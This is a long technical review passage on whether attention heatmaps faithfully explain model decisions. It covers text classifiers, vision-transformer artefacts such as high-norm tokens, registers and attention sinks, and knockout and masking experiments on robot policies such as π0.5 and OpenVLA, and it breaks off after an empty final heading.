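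Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, which slightly supports attention as an explanation. But in roughly 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the decision, although these models typically attended to ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith then ranked the weights and removed them from highest to lowest until the decision changed. In every model with an encoder, ranking by gradient required fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as ranking by attention did. In models with no encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Like Jain and Wallace's results, this supports the view that attention becomes a worse guide to the input once an encoder has mixed information from different parts of it.

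Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that developers have no good reason to use attention when they want to know which inputs mattered for a prediction. Saliency methods address exactly that question. A common one multiplies the gradient for each input by the input itself, and others hide an input and measure the change in the prediction. These methods typically cover the whole path from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one point along it. Gradient methods also take little compute, since they need only one additional backward pass through the network. Researchers have since tried gradient weighting on robot policies.

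Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that saliency methods have limits too. Hiding part of an input can produce something unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is unusual rather than because the hidden part mattered. Some saliency methods have also proved unreliable, and a list of importance scores shows little about how the inputs work together. They argue against using attention to score inputs, but still consider its role inside a model a good research subject.

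### Do heatmaps help people predict a model?

A map could be imperfectly faithful and still help people judge when to rely on a model. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested this with 180 people who had no background in computer vision or machine learning, divided into nine groups. All the groups saw images and a network's predictions of the bird species in them, and eight also each saw one type of explanation. The participants then judged which images the network would classify correctly.

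The five groups that saw heatmaps did not differ significantly from the group that saw no explanation. Groups that saw some other kinds of explanation did better. One kind used concepts such as stripes, and another showed what would have to change in the image for the network to give a different answer. People also rated the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 out of 9 for usefulness, and the three alternatives between 6.1 and 7.4.

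The paper's title is misleading, because none of the heatmaps shows attention weights. The network is VGG-16, a convolutional model, and the maps come from CAM, Grad-CAM, LIME, LRP and SmoothGrad, several of which belong to the families of saliency methods that Bastings and Filippova discuss. The study is therefore evidence about heatmaps as a format, and it found that highlighting regions of an image did not help novices predict a classifier's mistakes. Overlays on a robot's camera frames use the same format, so the finding is a reason to test whether they help. Engineers who know a robot well may get more out of them than the participants did.

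### The argument in transformers

Most of the models in the 2019 dispute had one attention layer and a recurrent encoder, but the argument from alternative attention also applies to transformers. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows that different attention weights can give exactly the same output. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so if there are more tokens than numbers in each value vector, some changes to the weights cancel out. The weights must also sum to 1, which removes one more degree of freedom. With n tokens and value vectors of length d, the weights can therefore change in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without changing the output.

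The four-camera version of ACT has 1,202 tokens, and its eight heads split vectors of 512 numbers into 64 numbers each. For one action query in one head, the attention weights could therefore change in at least 1,202 − 64 − 1 = 1,137 independent directions without affecting the action.

This proves less about heatmaps than it seems to. Weights cannot be negative, so when nearly all the attention is on one patch, the weights may be able to change very little, and the alternative maps may look the same as the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies in a new form, because the scores come from matching a query with the keys, and a query of 64 numbers can produce only a small part of all possible weightings of 1,202 tokens. Consistent with this, *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) found that the length of the key vectors strongly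 affects whether the weights are unique.

Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the attention that cancels out in a head's output and call the remainder "effective attention". In the language model BERT, the middle layers attend heavily to a marker that separates sentences. This peak disappears in the effective attention, which shows that a large weight can contribute nothing to a head's output.

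Recent experiments measure how well attention predicts the effects of interventions in much larger transformers. In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested four vision-language models, including Cosmos-Reason1-7B. They divided each image into regions, used attention knockout to block access to some of them, and recorded how much this lowered the probability of the text the model had generated. They then correlated these effects with those each attribution method predicted. Random scores set a baseline of about 0.30. Attention averaged over all layers and heads reached 0.40 or 0.41, simple gradients 0.62 to 0.64, and a method that passes relevance backwards through the network about 0.70.

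Averaging appears to cause much of the loss. Kang and colleagues also trained a linear formula that gives each head its own coefficient, and it reached 0.70 to 0.72 from attention weights alone. They built on *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), which had found the same for text. Average attention was a poor guide in some language models, while learned coefficients did about as well as running many interventions on every example. Attention weights in transformers therefore contain information about what the model uses, but averaging them loses much of it. To recover it, both teams trained on 2,000 examples with 32 interventions per example, and when Kang and colleagues applied coefficients from one type of task to another, the score fell to between 0.53 and 0.65.

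Attention rollout does not solve the problem either. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed image patches from a vision transformer one at a time, from most to least important according to each method, and then in reverse. If a ranking is faithful, the first curve should fall quickly and the second slowly. On ImageNet photographs, the gap between the curves was 0.27 for rollout and 0.34 to 0.38 for three other methods.

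In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) studied three models, including PaliGemma, which supplies the vision-language part of π0.5. Hiding the 30% of image patches with the most attention lowered PaliGemma's accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Judging how much of that drop is due to attention requires comparing it with the drop from hiding a random 30%. Across the three models, the number of separate bright areas in a map had a correlation of 0.001 with whether the answer was correct, so a map with a single bright spot does not indicate a correct answer.

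Some evidence also suggests that a faithful map might not look the way people expect. *Where To Look?* (2026) measured the causal importance of image patches in CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, and found a correlation of only 0.062 with whether a patch lay on the object in question. If the result holds beyond the study's small sample of 100 images, a map that spreads over the table and the background may sometimes be more accurate than one that outlines the mug.

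Changing attention directly has given a less certain result. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased the attention that several language models gave to punctuation and short grammatical words by 16% to 24%. Two of the models showed no change in behaviour. But the attention weights were already tiny, rising in one model from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and they did not check whether the increase held at the longer distances where they looked for an effect.

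### From text classifiers to robot policies

The mixing problem is the one that applies most directly to robot policies, because their layers mix image tokens much as a BiLSTM mixes words. The redundancy problem applies too. Two cameras may both show the cup, and the joint readings may already indicate how far the arm has moved, so a policy could often do without the patch that gets the most attention.

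The result with equal weights probably does not carry over to ACT. Text classifiers hardly needed attention, but Bastings and Filippova point out that equal weights make translation much worse. ACT is closer to translation in this respect, because its action queries get camera information only through cross-attention.

Small score changes could be ignored in the 2019 experiments, because a review stays negative whether its score is 0.01 or 0.02. A robot policy's outputs are continuous, so almost any intervention will change a joint angle slightly. Serrano and Smith also warn that a changed decision is too crude a test for models with many possible outputs. A researcher has to choose how large a physical change to tolerate, and that tolerance will vary within a task. A centimetre makes little difference while the arm crosses an empty table, but it can ruin a grasp.

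A robot's actions also change the images it sees next, so its errors can accumulate across steps in a way that a classifier's do not. Suppose alternative attention shifts the gripper one millimetre off course at each step. If the errors all point the same way, the gripper will be five centimetres off after 50 steps. If the policy corrects itself from each new image, the error may never grow. A comparison on single frames cannot distinguish these cases, so the experimenter has to keep the alternative attention in place for whole episodes and count successes.

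Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with random seeds would be easy to apply to robot policies, at least small ones. For example, Yu and colleagues contrast the attention maps of JAM and ImageWAM. If copies of a single policy trained from different seeds differed just as much, that contrast would be weak evidence about the two training methods.

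## Bright patches on empty background: artefacts in vision transformers

An attention map's brightest patch is sometimes in a corner of the frame or on a blank wall, far from anything the robot could handle. Pretrained networks often produce such patches, so they are not necessarily a sign of a fault in the policy. The vision encoder may be using the patch to store information about the whole image. Or the patch may be an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention but passes on very little information. A policy built on a pretrained network can inherit both behaviours.

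### High-norm tokens

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that LOST, a method for finding objects in images, worked well with the vision model DINO but unexpectedly poorly with its stronger successor DINOv2, one of OpenVLA's two vision networks. DINO's attention maps followed the objects, while DINOv2's had isolated bright spots, often in the background.

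The tokens at these spots had output vectors with an unusually high norm, or length. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but a small separate group had far higher values. Darcet and colleagues set a cutoff of 150 by hand and found 2.37% of tokens above it, equivalent to about six patches on a 16-by-16 grid. These outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DeiT-III, which learns from labelled images, had outliers in smaller versions too, while the original DINO had none.

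The outliers formed on patches that closely resembled their four neighbours, as patches of a plain background do. They were also more common near the border of the image, probably because photographers put their subject in the middle. Images from a fixed camera above a table also tend to be emptiest near the edge, so a bright corner in a robot's heatmap could come from outliers on empty patches too.

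To find out what the outliers contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models, called probes, to predict various things from a single token.

| Prediction from one DINOv2 token | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position in the image | 41.7% correct | 22.8% correct |
| Average error in position, in grid cells | 0.79 | 5.09 |
| Error in reconstructing the patch's pixels | 18.38 | 25.23 |
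| Type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% correct | 79.1% correct |
| Type of car in the image | 10.8% correct | 85.2% correct |

The high-norm tokens contained less information about their own patch than other tokens did, and much more about the image as a whole. Darcet and colleagues infer that the network learns to recognise redundant patches and reuses their tokens to store and process global information. A policy that attends to such a token may be getting useful information about the whole image rather than about the background patch under the bright spot.

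Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, reproduced most of these results but found that bright patches and high-norm tokens do not always coincide. In the large version of DINOv2, one patch dominated the attention map although its norm was ordinary. Someone who suspects an artefact therefore has to measure the norms, because the heatmap doesn't show them. The researchers also tested Swin, which computes attention within small windows, and found that its high-norm tokens were slightly better than ordinary ones at reconstructing their own pixels.

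### What an ordinary patch token contains

The probes also show that information spreads between ordinary patches. A linear model given one randomly chosen ordinary token predicted the correct ImageNet category, out of 1,000, for 65.8% of images. A 14-by-14-pixel patch of fur or grass would rarely be enough to identify the category, so the token must contain information from elsewhere in the image.

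This mixing can build up quickly. If each layer of self-attention replaced a tenth of a token's content with content from other patches, only about 8% of the original would remain after 24 layers. Real networks preserve more local detail than in this simple model, since the probe could locate an ordinary token to within about one grid cell on average. Even so, a bright spot over a mug can reflect the rest of the scene as well as the mug.

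### Registers

Darcet and colleagues thought it was harmless for the model to store information this way, except that it used image tokens to do so. They added a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. Registers start from learned values and pass through every layer with the other tokens, and the network discards them at the end. When they trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III with registers, the outliers disappeared from the image tokens. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, but they generally used four, which adds less than 2% to the computation.

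The global information moved into the registers. In a DINOv2 model without registers, the aircraft could be identified from an outlier token 73.3% of the time and from an ordinary patch 15.5% of the time. In a model with one register, the figures were 71.1% for the register and 14.5% for an ordinary patch. Accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, rising from 84.3% to 84.8% for DINOv2. The effect on object discovery was larger but less consistent. LOST's score on one set of photographs rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 with OpenCLIP.

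Registers of this kind require retraining the encoder from scratch. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids this. In an OpenCLIP model, fewer than ten neurons in one layer were highly active at exactly the positions where outliers were about to form. When Jiang and colleagues copied the highest activation of such neurons to a different patch and set their activations to zero everywhere else, the outliers moved to that patch. They could also arrange the outliers in the shape of a heart. When they moved the activations to an added blank token, it worked as a register without any training, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 77%.

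Jiang and colleagues also tested what the outliers do. When they set the neurons to zero without moving the activity elsewhere, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%. The network therefore needs the outliers, but the image information stored in them may not be what matters, since Jiang and colleagues note that a fixed bias in the attention could fill the same role. In another experiment, they used photographs of objects with a misleading word written on them. The word fooled the vision-language model CLIP 50.5% of the time. Moving the outliers onto the patches with the text in effect erased those patches, and the word then fooled CLIP only 7.5% of the time, about as rarely as when they painted over the text.

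They also added a run-time register to the vision encoder of a LLaVA model, which answers questions about images. The bright background spots disappeared from the language model's attention maps, making them much easier to read, while the average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2.

Many robot policies, including OpenVLA and π0.5, use the vision encoder SigLIP. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that outliers are substantially more severe in SigLIP's successor, SigLIP2, whose published versions have no trained registers. Adding registers at run time reduced the outliers in SigLIP2 too.

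### Attention sinks in language models

Attention sinks arise because the softmax makes each query's attention weights add up to 1. Suppose a head transfers information about handles. When the current frame contains no handle, the head still has to distribute all of its attention. If some token has a key that matches almost every query and a value vector close to zero, the head can give that token most of the weight and add almost nothing to the query's vector.

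In language models, the first token often has this role. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of several language models in which the first token received more than 30% of the attention, on average, in over 90% of the heads. The first token is convenient for this role because the causal mask lets every later token attend to it.

### Weight and contribution

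A sink can look bright on an attention map yet contribute little to the attention output. Suppose an action query gives a patch of wall a weight of 0.6 and a patch of a cup a weight of 0.2. The wall's value vector has length 0.1 and the cup's has length 2. The wall then adds a vector of length 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the cup adds one of length 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The cup contributes almost seven times as much as the wall, despite having a third of its attention weight.

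Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this into a correction for attention maps. A head's output for one query is

α₁f(x₁) + α₂f(x₂) + … + αₙf(xₙ)

where αⱼ is the attention weight on token j, and f(xⱼ) is that token's value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. Instead of αⱼ, they plot the length of the whole term, ‖αⱼf(xⱼ)‖. To combine several heads, they add up the vectors that the heads take from the same token and then measure the length of the sum.

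They tested the correction on BERT, the language model whose attention peak on a separator marker disappears in Brunner and colleagues' effective attention. The marker also contributed little by the corrected measure. Its attention weight and the length of its transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words, so the marker's vector tended to be short where its weight was large.

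For translation, people had marked which German word corresponds to which English one, so the model's word matches could be checked against theirs. In the best layer, matching words by attention weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and matching them by corrected contribution gave 25.0%. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%, so even with the correction, most layers were a poor guide to which words belong together.

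The measure also has limits that matter for robots. Two long vectors pointing in opposite directions each count as large contributions, even though they cancel out, and later layers may ignore what a head adds. A corrected map still assigns all of a token's mixed content to one patch. Researchers have nevertheless begun to use the correction on robot policies. For example, *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) applies it to π0.5 and to GR00T N1.7, another VLA, to compare the contributions of the instruction, the images and the robot's state.

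### Removing sinks from vision-language models

Image patches can become sinks too. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave high weights to the same few background patches whether it was processing "knife" or "cup". The tokens at these patches had extreme values in the same two dimensions as the language model's first token. LLaVA's language model is Llama 2, which OpenVLA also uses.

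They then stopped the text tokens from attending to the sink patches, and performance hardly changed. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens lowered performance significantly. The sinks' contributions, measured with Kobayashi and colleagues' method, were also much smaller than those of other image tokens.

When a sink patch is removed, most of its attention moves to another sink. In one example from *VisiPruner* (2025), the removed patches had held 0.053 of the attention, and the sinks in the text gained 0.051.

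Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. They studied ten vision-language models and counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. In seven of the models, sinks received between about a quarter and four fifths of all attention to the image. The language model seems largely responsible. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but use different language models, and sinks received 2% of the image attention in the first and 24% in the second.

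The sinks' keys all pointed in the same direction as the key of the main sink in the text. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by giving that key to eight random image tokens, which then received 91% to 97% of the attention to the image. They also removed the shared direction from the sinks' keys and left the sinks' values unchanged. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the most attended patch was never on the target object before this edit and was on it in 41% of images afterwards. The model's accuracy was 73% before and after the edit.

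The Gemma-4 models are an exception. Most of their layers attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, so the question tokens often can't attend to the sink in the text, and image patches take its place. These patches have value vectors of ordinary size and supply most of the attention output in their layers. A token can therefore attract attention for the same reason as a sink and still affect the result.

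In another experiment, *See What You Are Told* moved some of the sinks' attention to other image tokens. Doing this only in heads that focus on the image improved LLaVA's scores slightly, but doing it in every head reduced them to zero on all three benchmarks tested. The sink tokens may contribute little themselves, but many heads seem to depend on them to absorb attention.

A storage token and a sink can look identical on a heatmap. Probing the token shows what it contains, the length of its value vector shows how much it can pass on, and removing it shows whether the model's performance depends on it. A token can also be both. Darcet and colleagues noticed that OpenCLIP's outlier tokens were clearly visible in one layer's keys and queries but not in its values, so these high-norm tokens apparently passed on very little in that layer.

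### Measurements in robot policies

Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) describe finding the problem while debugging in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*. They had adapted π0.5, which uses a SigLIP So400m encoder, to simulated housework, and they plotted the attention from its action tokens to the images from three cameras. The same few cells were bright in every camera and every frame. Twelve cells received 31.9% of all the attention to the images.

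They traced this to SigLIP's position embeddings, the learned vectors that mark where each patch belongs. The average embedding had a norm of 22, compared with 313 for the brightest cell's. These spots therefore appeared at fixed grid positions, whereas Darcet and colleagues' outliers tended to form wherever the image was uniform.

Larchenko and colleagues added registers to the encoder and continued training, but at first the registers hardly changed and the bright cells stayed. They then copied the position embeddings of the brightest cells into the registers and replaced each original embedding with the average of its neighbours. The training loss rose, then recovered within a few hundred steps. Afterwards, the maps followed objects and grippers.

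The published before-and-after pictures exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because they show different tasks and use different colour scales. Larchenko and colleagues ran no comparison that isolates the change, and they say they have no evidence that it made the robot more successful. They call the bright cells "content-free", but they did not probe or remove them, so they could not rule out that the cells stored something useful.

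In π0.5, the strongest sink is the token that marks the beginning of the input, which is outside the image. Zheng and colleagues found this by measuring attention from the policy's action queries in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. The figures below are from the second of 18 layers.

| | Beginning marker | All image tokens | All language tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attention | 0.780 | 0.012 | 0.112 |
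| Typical length of value vector | 0.73 | 12.50 | 6.19 |
| Product | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

The products are only a rough guide, because they don't account for direction. Still, by this measure the marker exceeds the image by a factor of about 4 instead of 65, and the language tokens exceed the marker. An overlay for this layer would show only how the image's 1.2% of the attention is distributed.

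Replacing the marker's value vector with one from a different scene barely changed the actions, so the vector carries practically no information about the current scene. Setting the vector to zero did change the actions, and success rose from 107 to 140 of 250 episodes in one run and by six percentage points in another. The marker apparently acts as a constant bias on the actions, which is unhelpful in these tasks.

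*VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) described the first and last action tokens in a chunk as "radial action sinks" because they attract extra attention. Zheng and colleagues also tested this claim in π0.5. They found that these tokens have value vectors of normal length and that the extra attention comes from the way the model encodes position. High attention alone was therefore not enough to identify a sink.

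Registers in a robot policy may carry information that the policy uses. *RetoVLA* (2025) feeds the encoder's register tokens to the part of the policy that produces actions. Replacing these tokens with random noise significantly lowered the success rate, which the paper takes as evidence that they encode meaningful spatial information. But the success rate could also have dropped because the policy was never trained on such noise. Registers from a different scene, like Zheng and colleagues' replacement vectors, would be a better control.

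*Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) reports that attention maps from OpenVLA, whose vision encoder combines SigLIP and DINOv2, are diffuse and spread into the background, and attributes this to attention sinks. But a sink concentrates attention on a few tokens, so diffuse maps are weak evidence for one. Measuring the value vectors or blocking the suspected tokens would be more informative.

*Beyond Attention Magnitude* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed highly attended tokens from CogACT, a policy with the same two encoders. The policy kept only 45 of its 256 image tokens, either the most attended ones or a set ranked lower by attention. On drawer tasks, it succeeded 77.3% of the time with the lower-ranked set, compared with 72.7% with all 256 tokens. On tasks that involved moving one object near another, it did better with the most attended tokens (80.0%) than with the lower-ranked set (73.8%).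 The drawer result is consistent with artefacts harming the policy, but the removed tokens could equally have shown real objects that misled it.

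## π0.5 and OpenVLA: attended regions compared with regions the policy needs

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi and colleagues measure where π0.5 and OpenVLA attend, then use attention knockout and masking to check whether the attended regions are the ones each policy needs. By one measure, OpenVLA's attention maps are much tidier than π0.5's, but OpenVLA depends less on the connection those maps show.

### Measuring where attention falls

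Shi and colleagues recorded attention while the policies carried out the tasks in LIBERO-10. At each step they averaged the action queries' attention to each image patch, and the simulator supplied the outlines of the robot and of the objects in the task. They compared each map with the outlines in three ways:

- Mass is the share of the image attention that falls inside the outline.
- IoU₉₀, or intersection over union above the 90th percentile, uses only the brightest tenth of the patches. It divides the number of bright patches inside the outline by the number of patches that are bright, inside the outline, or both.
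- Peak hit is the share of steps at which the single brightest patch lies inside the outline.

| Whole episodes, LIBERO-10 | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass, robot and objects | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| IoU₉₀, robot and objects | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| IoU₉₀, objects only | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Peak hit, robot and objects | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The highest possible IoU depends on the size of the outline, so a low score can still mean that most of the bright patches are inside it. On a 16-by-16 grid, the brightest tenth is about 26 patches. If the robot and objects cover 100 patches, the best possible score is 26/100, or 0.26, and a score of 0.22 means that 23 of the 26 bright patches are inside. If they cover only 40 patches, the same score means that 12 of the 26 are inside. Mass also depends on the outline's size, because a perfectly even map would score the share of the image that the outline covers. Shi and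 colleagues don't report the outlines' areas, so it is hard to tell how far the attention departs from an even spread. They describe attention IoU as a conservative measure of localisation that depends on the simulator's outlines and the size of the patches.

The two policies differ most in peak hit. OpenVLA's brightest patch is almost always on the robot or a relevant object, while π0.5's is somewhere else in 37% of steps. But peak hit depends on a single patch, so one artefact can distort it. Larchenko and colleagues found a few cells in their version of π0.5 that were bright in every frame, and similar cells here would lower the peak-hit rate without changing the mass much.

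The outlines may also differ between the two policies. For π0.5, the separate peak-hit rates for the gripper, the rest of the arm and the objects add up to the combined rate of 0.63. For OpenVLA they add up to 1.19, so some patches must count towards more than one region. If OpenVLA's outlines include every patch they touch, its regions are larger and the attention peak is more likely to fall inside one.

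Most LIBERO-10 tasks have two subgoals, so Shi and colleagues also compared the first and second halves of each episode. When the robot has to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, the attention moves from the stove to the pot. They conclude that the policies implicitly encode the order of the task. That may be true, but the gripper also moves from the stove to the pot, so a policy that always attended to the gripper and nearby objects would produce the same shift.

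### Blocking the connection that the map shows

An overlay shows attention from action queries to image tokens. Shi and colleagues blocked this connection in every layer and counted successes over 200 episodes per suite. They also blocked attention from actions to text, and the exchange between image and text before the policy starts producing an action. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) had used the same technique to trace how information from an image and a question reaches the position where a model gives its answer.

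| Success rate (%) | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, nothing blocked | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Actions to image | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Actions to text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| Image and text to each other | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| Image and text to each other, and actions to text | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
| OpenVLA, nothing blocked | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
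| Actions to image | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
| Actions to text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Prompt to image | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Blocking attention from actions to images lowers π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial from 98.5% to 0%, but lowers OpenVLA's only from 75.5% to 44%. OpenVLA also depends on this attention, especially for the long tasks in LIBERO-10, but much of its behaviour remains without the attention that an overlay would show.

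The policy still works when its action tokens can't attend to image tokens because image information can also reach them through the prompt, whose tokens can attend to the image. The token for "bowl", or even a token from the fixed wording around the instruction, can contain information about where things are, and the action tokens can get it by attending to those prompt tokens.

The route through the prompt may matter more than the direct one. When Shi and colleagues kept image information out of the prompt, OpenVLA failed every episode, although its action tokens could still attend to the image directly. The contrast with blocking the action tokens may be exaggerated, because OpenVLA computes the first of its seven action numbers at the last position of the prompt. Blocking the prompt's access to the image therefore also affects that number, while blocking the action tokens' access might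 not.

Vision-language models that don't control robots show a similar pattern. According to *What's in the Image?* (2024), one model kept an F1 score of 0.4 when the words it generated could not attend to the image, but failed completely when the query's words could not attend to it. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) describes attention from the question to the image as the main route by which visual evidence enters the question's tokens in LLaVA-1.6-7B.

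OpenVLA also fails every time if its actions can't attend to the prompt. The blocked tokens hold both the instruction and image information they have absorbed, so the experiment can't show whether the policy depends heavily on language.

In π0.5, information seems to flow the other way, from the text into the image tokens. Blocking attention from actions to text has little effect outside LIBERO-10, and Shi and colleagues conclude that language has a limited role in π0.5 while it produces actions. The LIBERO-Goal results complicate that conclusion. Only the instruction distinguishes the tasks in LIBERO-Goal, yet the policy still succeeds 96.5% of the time when its actions can't attend to the text. Success falls to 11.5% when image and text can't attend to each other. The instruction therefore probably reaches the actions through the image tokens, which can attend to the text in π0.5. A patch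 in a π0.5 heatmap may be bright partly because its token carries information from the instruction.

On LIBERO-10, separating image and text reduces π0.5's success rate from 93.5% to 0. Blocking attention from actions to text as well removes still more information, but brings success back up to 71.5%. The text tokens that π0.5 builds without access to the image apparently disrupt its actions. So a collapse after knockout, here or elsewhere in the table, can come from abnormal vectors that the intervention created, and doesn't always mean that the policy lacked something it needed. Shi and colleagues warn against equating such failures with the ones that occur naturally. They leave activation patching, which copies internal states from one run into another, for future work.

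In π0.5, the action queries send roughly 28% to 45% of their attention to the beginning marker, the attention sink that Zheng and colleagues studied. Blocking this marker and the newline token lowers the LIBERO-10 score by 36 points, while blocking the words of the instruction lowers it by only 7.5. The policy may need the marker mainly to absorb surplus attention. The total attention to "text" in π0.5 is therefore a poor measure of how much the policy uses language, because most of that attention goes to this marker.

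Attention did match the knockout results at the level of layers. In π0.5, the coupling between actions and images is strongest in layer 14 (of layers 0 to 17), close to where removing the image does the most damage. When Shi and colleagues blocked the image layer by layer on LIBERO-10, success fell to 4% at the most vulnerable layer. In OpenVLA, the damage was spread over a wider range of layers. An overlay from a π0.5 layer chosen using the knockout results is therefore more likely to show something the policy needs than one from an arbitrary layer.

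### Hiding regions, and what to put in their place

Knockout cuts connections between tokens, but because tokens mix information, it doesn't show which parts of the scene matter. To test that, Shi and colleagues masked parts of the image with background colour, black or a coarse mosaic.

They also tested OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions and receives proprioception. The first row of the table gives each policy's average success rate over the four LIBERO suites with nothing hidden, and the other rows give the drop from that average in percentage points.

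| Hidden region and fill | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden (success, %) | 86.6 | 69.5 | 96.2 |
| Target objects, background colour | 76.5 | 47.8 | 60.3 |
| Target objects, black | 45.9 | 16.3 | 47.3 |
| Target objects, mosaic | 29.2 | 13.9 | 18.5 |
| Gripper, background colour | 52.9 | 52.3 | 3.1 |
| Gripper, black | 6.7 | 8.7 | 1.6 |
| Gripper, mosaic | 12.5 | 34.5 | −0.4 |
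| Whole robot, background colour | 56.3 | 69.4 | 18.4 |
| Whole robot, black | 14.5 | 66.0 | 8.8 |
| Whole robot, mosaic | 18.6 | 66.9 | 4.2 |
| Robot without gripper, background colour | 7.0 | 46.5 | 5.0 |
| Robot without gripper, black | 4.9 | 47.8 | 4.4 |
| Robot without gripper, mosaic | 2.5 | 39.6 | 1.8 |
| Background, black | 25.3 | 30.0 | 27.1 |
| Background, mosaic | 7.8 | 2.8 | 4.9 |

These figures have a different baseline from the knockout results. With nothing hidden, π0.5 succeeds 75% of the time on LIBERO-10, compared with 93.5% in the knockout baseline. Shi and colleagues don't explain the gap, so a loss in one table can't be subtracted from a success rate in the other.

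The choice of fill can reverse a conclusion. Hiding the gripper lowers π0.5's success rate by 52.9 points if the fill is background colour and by 6.7 if it is black, so a researcher who had tried only black would have reported that π0.5 barely uses its view of the gripper. The gap is wider on LIBERO-Object, where success is 95.6% with the gripper visible, 97.4% with the black fill and 3.2% with the background fill.

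This is probably because a black patch can leave the gripper's silhouette visible. If so, π0.5 needs the gripper's position but not its texture. Filling a region with background colour tests whether the policy needs any visible trace of it, while black and mosaic fills mostly test whether the policy needs the details.

The fill used to hide part of an image can also affect the model's output. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out pixels skews an image classifier's predictions towards unrelated classes and hinders its use of what remains visible. In a vision transformer, leaving out the tokens for the hidden patches substantially reduced this bias. Shi and colleagues' background figures may have the same problem. Every policy drops 25 to 30 points when the background is blacked out, which they take as evidence that the policies exploit the layout of the scene.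 But the training data contains nothing like a frame that is black except for the robot and a few objects. With the mosaic fill, policies drop at most 8 points. That also fits their explanation, because the mosaic keeps the rough layout, so comparing these two fills isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

The most dependable results are those that hold for every fill. Hiding the whole robot lowers OpenVLA's performance by 66 to 69 points whichever fill is used, so its need for a view of the robot is hard to attribute to the fill. Hiding the target objects lowers π0.5's performance with all three fills, although the drop ranges from 29 to 76 points. These figures lack a comparison with random regions of the same size, a control that another experiment on π0.5 includes.

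In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) set the simulator to leave a chosen part of the robot or an object out of one camera's image without changing the physics. The image showed whatever was behind the missing item, so they didn't have to choose a fill. This is a cleaner version of the background-colour test, but it isn't possible with a real camera. When the objects were missing from the main camera's view, success fell from about 95% to between 36% and 57% across π0.5 and GR00T.

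Suh and colleagues also replaced whole camera images with either a black frame or a frozen copy of an earlier image. The frozen image lowered success rates more, even though it looks much more natural, perhaps because it shows the gripper in a false position. π0.5 succeeded in 28.9% of episodes when the main camera was black from the start, but each policy succeeded in less than 10% when that camera was frozen.

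The frozen frames also show why a masking test should run for whole episodes. In the first 20 steps after the wrist camera froze, the policies moved in almost exactly the same direction as with a working camera (median cosine similarity 0.99 to 1.00). By steps 50 to 79, the similarity was close to zero. Comparing actions on only the first few frames would have suggested that the policies didn't need new wrist images.

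A policy can also succeed without seeing the object it is supposed to pick up. Shi and colleagues applied the same masks to X-VLA, a smaller VLA with 0.9 billion parameters. On LIBERO-Object, it succeeded 98.6% of the time normally and 94.2% with the target objects painted over in the background colour. Painting over the robot cut success to 63.2%. X-VLA may have learned where the objects usually stand, in which case a heatmap that highlighted the target would mark a region the policy hardly needs. On the longer tasks of LIBERO-10, however, painting over the targets cut success from 96% to 46.4%.

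### Setting attention beside need

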